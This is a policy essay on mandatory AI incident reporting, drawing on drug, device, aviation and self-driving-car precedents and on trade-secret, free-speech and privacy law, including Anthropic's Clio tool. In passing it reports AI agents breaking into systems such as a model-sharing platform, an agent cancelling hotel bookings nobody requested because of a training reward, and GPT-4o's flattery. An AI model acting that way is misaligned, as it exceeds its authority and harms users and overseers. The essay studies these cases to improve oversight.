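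With under-reporting on this scale, the number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of harm. If 1,000 patients suffer a reaction and 94 per cent of cases go unreported, the regulator receives 60 reports. If twice as many doctors report after reading a newspaper story, the count doubles although the drug is no more dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer that reports forty anomalies may be looking harder than a rival that reports two, so a regulator that treats the count as a safety score could penalise a developer for looking harder.

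Fear of lawsuits explains part of the underreporting. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Most unreported incidents are probably mild. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. Reports of harmless incidents are still useful because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone.

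A report of a bad reaction to a drug rarely establishes that the drug caused it, because patients who take a medicine also fall ill for other reasons. The FDA's analysts look for combinations of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected. They then need other evidence, such as patient records, to test whether the drug is responsible. This process has led to new warnings and the withdrawal of some drugs.

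The FDA also kept many device reports out of public view. Under its *alternative summary reporting* programme, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The summaries went into an internal database that doctors could not search. In March 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had been recorded in it since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions.

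The FDA closed the programme that summer and released the old data, some 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. It later placed staplers for internal use under stricter rules. The FDA had held the reports for years but took stronger action only after a journalist published their number. The timing strongly suggests that publicity caused the change, though one case can't prove it. Summaries were a reasonable way to handle thousands of similar malfunctions, but the FDA should have included the totals in its public database. An AI regulator may well need similar summaries for recurring flaws.

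### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for AI agents, since they also run on trained models and act in the world. In June 2021 the road safety regulator NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or more advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them. An amendment in June 2025 extended this deadline to five days and ended the requirement to report some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

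The order gave NHTSA a much fuller view of crashes, but the companies' numbers are hard to compare. A company whose cars transmit data will learn of nearly every crash, while one whose cars do not may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The reports also leave out each fleet's mileage. NHTSA publishes the data but lets companies claim confidentiality for the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla routinely did so, while Waymo left its descriptions public. Without those details, outsiders can count Tesla's crashes but learn little about why they happened.

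NHTSA could see the full reports, and crash data contributed to an investigation that ended in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their Autopilot software. A few months later, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the change had worked, because crashes had continued. Tesla had changed its software, but it was unclear whether the cars were safer.

Before it had crash reports on this scale, California tried to measure the technology's behaviour directly by requiring companies testing automated cars to report each year how often a human driver took over because the system had failed or safety required it. These *disengagements* resemble anomalous AI behaviour in that most involve no harm. For 2019 Baidu reported one per 18,050 miles and Waymo one per 13,219, which made Baidu look safer, but Baidu's figure came from much less driving. It recorded six disengagements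 in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo drove 1.45 million miles.

Critics, including Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-taxi company Cruise, objected that companies decided which interventions counted and how difficult their routes were. A company could improve its figure by driving on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they took over, which is dangerous. Any duty to report AI anomalies carries a similar and serious risk. If the public ranks developers by how many anomalies they report, developers will have reason to test their models less severely.

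A company that files an incomplete incident report can have its permits suspended, as Cruise did in California in 2023. On 2 October, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff had played video of the crash to officials, but the connection was poor and the staff did not point out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

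The cause was not hard to find once the authorities had the full video. The software had misidentified the type of collision and chosen the wrong response, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software. The company later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. The suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines. The company never resumed its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024.

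Vague reporting rules make it easier for companies to leave out information. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers once exploited unclear requirements about which defect documents they had to give NHTSA. The companies denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults NHTSA had identified.

### Whether AI providers meet the conditions

People and companies file many reports when staying silent would hurt them more than reporting. Pilots who report gain protection from penalties, and carmakers that report avoid sanctions like the one Cruise received. But reports lead to changes only when somebody has the time and independence to look for patterns in them. Their accuracy depends on a second source, such as a recorder or another agency, that can reveal what a report left out.

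The aviation model suits AI providers poorly. Wei and Heim doubt that a voluntary system would get enough support from developers, who compete closely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. They also point out that some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which are rare in the AI industry. Google's silence about its May break-ins, while it competed with two companies that had disclosed theirs, suggests their doubt is justified.

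There are also too few developers for anonymity to work. The European evaluation found that readers could sometimes identify people in a small organisation's report from the circumstances alone. If a report described an unnamed frontier developer whose agents had attacked a model-sharing platform, readers would have very few companies to choose from. A regulator can keep such a report confidential, but removing names, as NASA does, would not hide the company's identity from its competitors.

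The safe harbour needs adapting too. It works for pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer. They would need legal protection against dismissal and a confidential channel outside the company, preferably run by a body that imposes no fines. Reporting by the company itself would have to be compulsory. A safe harbour could reduce the company's penalty for a failed safeguard if it reported the failure quickly and fully. This protection should lapse if the company left out something material, as Cruise did, and should not limit what victims can claim.

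Under-reporting should be easier to detect among large AI providers because there are few of them. The FDA cannot visit every hospital to count unreported incidents, but a regulator could check a sample of logs at each frontier developer against the reports it had received. This would depend on a duty to keep the logs. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies may write fewer incident documents if they expect those documents to be used against them in court, so a reporting duty alone could leave investigators with fewer records.

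Competition doesn't always prevent companies from learning from each other. OpenAI's public admission of its part in the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its stored runs soon afterwards. The two companies had no formal channel for sharing such information. If they had, OpenAI might have sent a warning in late May about unauthorised internet access, even though it had no attack to admit then.

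Incident reporting is most likely to go wrong at the analysis stage. Volunteers already collect AI failures in public databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that these lack the investigators that aviation has. AI incidents also cross industries, from hotels to hospitals, so no single agency has all the necessary expertise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for better monitoring of AI after its release and discusses government-run reporting as a way to achieve it. European aviation authorities received nearly 300,000 reports a year under such a system, which had a clear deadline, but lacked the staff to study them properly. An AI regulator would start with far fewer reports, and would need engineers who can read activity logs before it needed the capacity to receive more reports.

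## What providers may withhold as trade secrets

Regulators can read only the logs that companies hand over, and parts of those logs would be valuable to competitors. AI developers may therefore claim trade secrecy for reports of anomalous behaviour, as Tesla claimed confidentiality for its crash descriptions. Most of what a victim or customer needs to know would be hard to claim as a secret, but it is more difficult to decide whether developers may withhold the parts that explain why a model acted as it did.

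### The definition in America and Europe

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law of 2016, protects business or technical information if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same conditions. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general descriptions, because only the instructions would let a rival copy the work.

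Trade secret law protects companies' secrets mainly from competitors. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose secrets to authorities, or even to the public, for reasons of public interest. American law also protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to an official. That protection might not cover an engineer who reports strange AI behaviour that breaks no law.

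### Which parts of a log could qualify

| Information | Claim to secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That an event happened, when, and how many people it affected | Very weak | Victims often know already, and rivals cannot build anything with it |
| Names of affected customers | Possible | A customer list can be a trade secret |
| Version of a released model | Very weak | Customers choose it by name |
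| System prompt | Moderate | It may contain valuable methods, but users can sometimes extract it |
| Raw chain of thought | Strong if the developer hides it from customers | Rivals can train models on it |
| Tool calls and results | Usually weak | They record what the agent did, though they may expose a deployer's systems |
| Serving design | Strong for the details, weak for a build number | Good design makes a model cheaper to run |
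| Cause in training | Strong for the recipe, weak for a general account | The recipe took money and experiments to develop |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Strong until release | Rivals would learn what is possible and what is coming |

A provider cannot withhold a fact as a trade secret just because it is embarrassing. No competitor could improve its own model by learning that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Similarly, a hotel could object to someone publishing its guest list, but not to someone telling a guest that her booking was gone.

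The system prompt in the hotel's log belongs to the hotel, so the developer would be reporting another company's secret. A law should let the developer do this without the hotel's consent, because otherwise the hotel could block a report about damage its own agent did. Some prompts are no longer secret, such as Grok's system prompts, which xAI began publishing after the chatbot's replies about South Africa in May 2025.

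A developer can often explain what caused a behaviour without revealing the details of how it trains its models. OpenAI publicly linked GPT-4o's flattery to a training signal based on users' ratings, but did not publish the settings. A rival would struggle to copy anything from that account, though it might check whether its own use of ratings causes the same problem.

### Copying and attacks

Developers have a commercial reason to protect reasoning text, because competitors could use it for *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate another model's output. Reasoning text is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model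 on only 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and it beat an early version of o1 at competition mathematics.

The researchers had chosen those 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. A rival would learn very little from one run of the hotel's agent. The transcripts that METR examined after the Hugging Face attack would be more valuable, because they were far longer and involved an unreleased model. A regulator could publish the few lines relevant to an action and keep the rest confidential.

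Security is a separate reason for withholding details. A precise account of how an agent entered a system can help the next attacker even if it has no commercial value. This reason usually weakens once the system is fixed, whereas a trade secret can last as long as its owner protects it. For example, once Services Australia had taken the Medicare portal offline, protecting the portal was a poor reason to stay silent for nine more days. A weakness in a model can take longer to fix, especially in open-weight copies.

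### When disclosure takes a company's property

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Before Monsanto could sell its pesticides, it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety research on them, and Congress had changed the rules on that research over the years.

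Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it. From then until September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed to keep it confidential. The Court held that publishing data submitted in this period could be a taking, because Monsanto had relied on the guarantee. Companies that submitted health and safety data after that knew the law allowed the EPA to disclose it, so disclosure would not be a taking. The Court did not block disclosure even of the 1972–1978 data, but left Monsanto to seek compensation.

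Lawmakers therefore have good reason to settle the terms for AI reports early. California has promised since January 2026 to keep incident reports confidential. If it later published the old reports, developers could compare their position to Monsanto's in the middle period. The state could more safely set new terms for future reports. Hattingh similarly argues that lawmakers have a chance to set the rules while AI companies have few settled expectations.

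The comparison with pesticides is imperfect because American developers generally don't need a licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. AI developers could argue that selling access to a model is just as ordinary.

Courts assess most such claims by weighing the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, applied this test to an Oregon law on drug prices. Drug companies must send Oregon information about large price rises, and the state publishes it but withholds trade secrets unless the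 public interest requires disclosure. The industry's trade association argued that publishing any trade secret on public-interest grounds would be a taking. The court disagreed, partly because the loss would depend on the secret and on how much of it the state released. An AI developer would probably also have to show what publishing a particular field would cost it.

The case also shows how often companies claim secrecy. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. The trade association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had published none of the claimed information, and its lawyer said the lawsuit may have influenced this. If a state never overrules a claim, AI developers will probably mark as much as they can as trade secrets.

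The Supreme Court may revisit these rules. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear the drug companies' appeal (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). One proposed question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, 2026, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). A ruling for the drug companies would also help AI developers, since AI is much less tightly regulated than medicines.

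### When the government holds the report

A journalist can request a company's report from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy.

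An AI developer could meet this standard for most of an activity log without showing that a competitor would benefit from its release. Its claim would be weaker for the bare fact that an agent had entered a hospital's computers, because that is hardly commercial information and the hospital might announce it. Congress could avoid the argument by listing the facts that an agency must publish, so that a developer could not claim the government had promised to keep them private.

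### Objections to compelled speech

A company can also argue that a reporting duty violates its First Amendment right to free speech. The outcome often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must prove that the rule closely fits a compelling interest. *Intermediate scrutiny*, which courts usually apply to commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. A more lenient test applies to some duties to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information.

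In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that X was likely to win because these reports made companies express views on contested political questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had supported X, notes that the ruling concerned only certain reporting provisions. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

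Regulators can reduce the legal risk by asking for actions, times and effects before they ask for judgements. A report that an agent cancelled eleven bookings on 3 December, for example, states facts about a service, while a duty to say whether a model holds extremist opinions would be much closer to the provisions that California lost.

In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the Oregon drug law under intermediate scrutiny. It distinguished reports to a government agency from warnings that a company must give directly to customers, and noted that reporting duties are common. One of its examples was the duty of medical device makers to report injuries and other adverse events, which closely resembles AI incident reporting. But a reporting duty can face strict scrutiny even if the reports are confidential, because the same court applied strict scrutiny to such a duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024).

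The Oregon decision also did not settle whether reports on unreleased AI models are commercial speech. The court classed the reports in that case as commercial speech because they concerned particular drugs already on sale. All four cases described at the beginning arose in training or evaluation, and some involved models that were not on sale. A developer could argue that a report on an unreleased model is not commercial speech. The state could reply that a factual accident report expresses no political message.

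### xAI's challenge to California

A lawsuit over training data may settle more of the law on what providers can withhold. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to develop their models. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether they contain personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law was too vague, took its property and compelled it to speak.

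In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his order as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had described its secrets too abstractly for him to find that it would probably win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that wants to withhold part of a log will probably have to identify that part and explain its value, if necessary in private to the judge.

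The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). xAI appealed and asked for strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based only on property or vagueness would probably damage those laws less.

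The appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Its judges appeared sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited recent decisions on drug prices and climate reports, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish their summaries.

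The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treat AI disclosure similarly, a duty to report what an agent did may be safer from legal challenge than a duty to publish the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

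### Confidentiality under the AI Act and SB 53

The EU's AI Act mostly protects secrets after the regulator has received them. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, must secure what they receive and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 applies these protections to information about serious incidents with the largest models, and it expressly covers trade secrets. A developer therefore cannot withhold information from the AI Office merely by calling it a trade secret.

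Article 78 still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. But the deletion rule could make patterns harder to detect, because a regulator may recognise one only when a similar event occurs years later. The regulator could keep a short description of each event, without the secrets, after deleting the full log.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. This right does not extend to the incident reports developers send to the state.

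The state's yearly summary of incidents must not reveal anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. State officials may share full reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must consider these risks first. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls such provisions a "safety valve" against claims that the state has taken property, but warns that they may undercut transparency.

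SB 53 does not require developers to automatically send the state their unredacted safety documents, so officials might check a redaction only if they already suspect it is unjustified. Routinely checking a random sample of redactions would be a stronger safeguard and would not expose secrets to the public.

### Safety findings that chemical companies cannot hide

American chemical law treats evidence that a product is dangerous differently from the method of making it. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must immediately inform the EPA when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. This duty applies even if the chemical has not yet injured anyone. EPA guidance generally allows 30 days, but companies must report emergencies at once.

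Under Section 14 of the same law, companies cannot keep most health and safety studies of chemicals on the market secret, but they can withhold details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. An AI rule could similarly make public what a model did, under what conditions and how often, while letting providers withhold how they trained it. This line is harder to draw for AI, because a model's chain of thought can be both evidence of danger and a valuable commercial product.

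Some companies sent the EPA warnings under this law but claimed the chemical's name as confidential, so readers could not tell which substance was dangerous. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would generally reject such claims when the name was already on the public part of its chemical inventory. An AI incident report that omitted the name of a released model would similarly leave the model's other customers unable to protect themselves.

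Breaching the duty to warn also carries penalties. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The case took more than two decades to emerge, so a reporting duty without inspections may do little to stop a company from withholding its findings.

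Since 2016, chemical companies have had to justify most secrecy claims when they make them. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them, and the EPA must review a sample of claims. Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a secret about an unreleased model may lose its value within months. A claim could instead expire when the developer releases the model, and the developer could have the right to ask for more time.

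### One incident in three versions

Suppose the developer of the hotel's agent eventually traces the eleven cancellations to a training exercise. The exercise had rewarded agents for removing conflicts before they changed a booking, and a copy of the model trained without it no longer cancels anything. The developer could describe the incident differently for three groups of readers:

| Part of the report | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
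|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Eleven unrequested cancellations on 3 December, with the full log | The sequence of actions | Eleven unrequested cancellations on 3 December |
| Companies | Developer, host and hotel | Developer | Developer; the hotel tells its guests directly |
| Model | Exact version, build and settings | Released version and type of tools | Released version |
| Instructions | Complete system prompt | Paraphrase of the relevant instruction | Statement that nobody requested the cancellations |
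| Reasoning | Complete chain of thought | Short extract about conflicting bookings | One-sentence summary |
| Cause | Training exercise, change log and test results | General type of reward and a test for the same fault | Reward in training that encouraged the agent to remove conflicts |
| Remedy | Evidence that the repair works | Test results | Advice to update the model and limit bulk changes |

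The regulator still gets almost all the evidence, except guests' names if the developer has replaced them with codes. But it can't quote the secret parts when it explains its decision, and it has to protect files that thieves would want. The regulator should receive its version first, because the hotel's other guests may need a warning before the developer has found the cause.

Without the withheld details, other developers cannot reproduce the event exactly. They can give their own agents a similar booking task and count the unrequested cancellations, but a low count may mean only that their test missed the fault. Details of the training exercise would help them search for the fault, but also help them copy the developer's methods. A confidentiality agreement could let their safety staff see more detail while forbidding them to train models on the extract.

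Without the full log, the public cannot check the explanation. A hotel manager can act on the advice, but an independent researcher cannot tell whether the training exercise caused the cancellations. A guest who sues would need a court to order the developer to produce the log, perhaps with limits on who may read it. The public version should therefore record whether the regulator has examined the full log and agrees with the stated cause. It should also list each type of information the developer has removed and why, so that a journalist or a guest can challenge a particular omission.

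## How privacy limits what may be kept and handed over

A company can give up its own trade secrets, but it cannot waive the privacy of the people whose words are in its logs. A law on anomalous behaviour could require providers to keep conversations, search them for anomalies and give some to the state. European law places its strictest limits on keeping conversations, while American law mainly regulates handing them over.

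Privacy is a weak objection to keeping logs of a developer's own tests. No customer was talking to the model in any of the four cases of 2026. The logs may still contain personal data that an agent took from somebody else's system, and the developer should restrict access to it. The presence of that data does not justify deleting the rest of the logs after 30 days. The harder cases involve products in public use.

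### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and sex life, which people often discuss with chatbots.

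A provider that serves the hotel's agent usually handles the guests' data on the hotel's behalf. It must then follow the hotel's instructions and delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep them. It can't decide on its own to store a guest's email for a year in case the agent turns out to have misbehaved.

A statutory duty to keep logs would give the provider a lawful reason to do so and would override a guest's request for deletion. But the GDPR requires such a statute to serve a public interest and be proportionate to it, so lawmakers would have to justify how much text providers must keep and for how long. Data protection law already takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month retention rule for high-risk systems where the two conflict.

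Replacing names with codes, known as *pseudonymisation*, does not necessarily take a log outside the GDPR, because the company with the key can reverse it. The European Commission has proposed that data could be personal only for companies that can identify someone from it, according to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*. A regulator given a coded log without the key might then have fewer duties than the provider. The member states' negotiating position keeps the current definition of personal data but adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026).

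American law sets far fewer limits on keeping data. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. California's statute lets people ask a company to delete their data, but makes an exception for data the company is legally required to keep.

### The European rulings on bulk retention

In 2006 an EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. They had to store these records for between six months and two years so that the police could use them. The directive did not cover what people said or wrote.

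The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), an Irish challenge discussed by Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and set no objective limits on access to the records. The Court also held that keeping the records interfered with privacy even if nobody looked at them.

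*Tele2 Sverige* (2016) extended this reasoning to national laws. A member state may not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data, but it may order targeted retention to fight serious crime, for example in a particular area. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a genuine threat to its national security. It also let a state that suspects a serious crime order companies to preserve existing data quickly.

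A short retention period does not make indiscriminate retention lawful. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. Several AI providers now voluntarily keep text for 30 days, slightly longer than the four weeks in that law.

The Court has since paid more attention to how companies store the data. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, it allowed general retention of network addresses to fight ordinary offences, as long as companies keep them apart from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's life. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, applied similar reasoning to a Belgian law that requires telecoms companies to keep user data for 12 months. He concluded that the law breaches EU law because it does not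 ensure "genuinely watertight separation" between types of data (quoted by MLex). Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* (2026) notes that the Court may not follow him.

The Commission has considered proposing new EU rules on data retention for law enforcement. It had planned to finish assessing their effects in early 2026 but had not published the results by July (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

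### Would they apply to AI logs?

Most of these judgments interpret the ePrivacy Directive, which governs services that carry messages between people. A chatbot answers messages itself, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. A log mandate would also have a different purpose, since investigators would use the logs to examine a product's behaviour rather than to find criminals among its users.

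But the 2020 judgment also held that the GDPR, read with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, rules out national laws that require companies hosting online services to keep personal data generally and indiscriminately. An AI provider or a privacy group could cite that passage to challenge a logging mandate even if the ePrivacy Directive did not apply.

AI logs are also more revealing than telephone records. In 2014 the Court found that the old directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, because it did not cover the content of communications. That defence would not be available for a duty to keep the full text of conversations. The Charter does not allow a law to violate the essence of a right, however good the law's purpose.

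A duty to keep everyone's chatbot conversations for a year and open them to the police would therefore very probably fail in the EU. A duty limited to agents that can act on the outside world, with access only for safety investigators, would have a better chance. But it would still cover many innocent people, and the Court might not accept a restriction to one type of system as "targeted".

Szpunar's opinion suggests that the case for such a duty would be stronger if providers stored the technical fields, the text and the customers' identities separately, and combined them only for a confirmed event. The hotel's investigators could then see that an agent had cancelled eleven bookings, but would get the guest's email only after showing why they needed it.

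### How Clio searches conversations

Companies that keep conversations can search them with software that shows patterns to staff without showing them the text. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this, which works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
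2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and short summary.
4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings.
5. Staff explore the results on a map or in a tree, where they can compare groups by size, language or other features.

Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups.

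To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. The test is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but it didn't measure how well Clio would find a model's unexplained behaviour.

Clio can find patterns that nobody would notice in one conversation. It revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. It also showed that the company's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, searching the billion daily interactions in the earlier illustration would cost about $490,000 a day, so a provider would probably search a sample.

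Clio's main weakness is rare events, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the hotel's agent behaved strangely only once, Clio would drop the event because its group would be too small. An anomaly that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of one million. Clio would be much better at finding a change like GPT-4o's flattery, if someone asked a question that brought it out.

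When Anthropic investigates abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Someone investigating a single anomaly would also need this less protected version, but the strongest privacy claims apply to the version with both safeguards on.

### What outsiders found when they used it

In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study its users' conversations with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each team's study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only the groups into which the tool sorted the conversations and the size of each group. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text. Anthropic had the researchers try their questions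 on a public set of conversations first, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly about asking the model to name a problem in every conversation. The model will find one, however small, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. A regulator that asked "What did the assistant do that nobody requested?" would get a long list of trivial anomalies, so the question should allow the answer "nothing".

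Researchers also disagree about how private the results are. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65 per cent of artificial chats in their own copy of the system. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers their kind of attack possible but impractical against the real system. Lawmakers would be unwise to treat summaries like these as automatically anonymous.

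### When engineers could not see the conversations

Privacy controls can also make it slower to diagnose a fault that is already affecting users. During the serving faults of August and September 2025, Anthropic's rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says these limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

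Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and deployed its first fix on 2 September. It is unclear how much of this delay the privacy controls caused. The company's tests had also missed the decline, and its staff did not immediately connect a rise in complaints on 29 August with a change they had made that day.

Anthropic has promised better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy, and asks users to keep sending feedback. A provider could ask people who report a strange answer for permission to keep and read that conversation. This would work well for stray Thai characters in an English reply, but less well for flattery, which many users enjoy, or when an agent's behaviour affects someone who never sees its conversation, such as a hotel guest.

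### When American companies may hand over text

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public to disclose the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and protecting the company's own rights or property. Government agencies can force disclosure, but in practice they usually need a warrant to obtain the contents.

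How far this law covers chatbots is unsettled. One part protects material that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company is not allowed to access it for other purposes. A provider whose terms let it train models on conversations might therefore fall outside that part. Stricter privacy terms might bring a provider under it, which could make it harder for the provider to help an investigator.

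If the law does apply, an AI regulator could have trouble getting the text, because civil agencies can usually issue subpoenas but cannot obtain criminal search warrants. A state law that required a provider to disclose what federal law protects would probably be invalid, but Congress could add an exception for serious AI incidents. Until then, a regulator could ask the hotel for its own copy or for its consent to the disclosure.

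The Act already lets a government agency require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal order, and the agency can renew the request for another 90 days. An AI regulator needs a similar power, but would have to use it before the provider's normal retention period ran out.

### Hotel registers and Airbnb's customer data

The Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses from having to hand over their records on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city law that made them record guests' details, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

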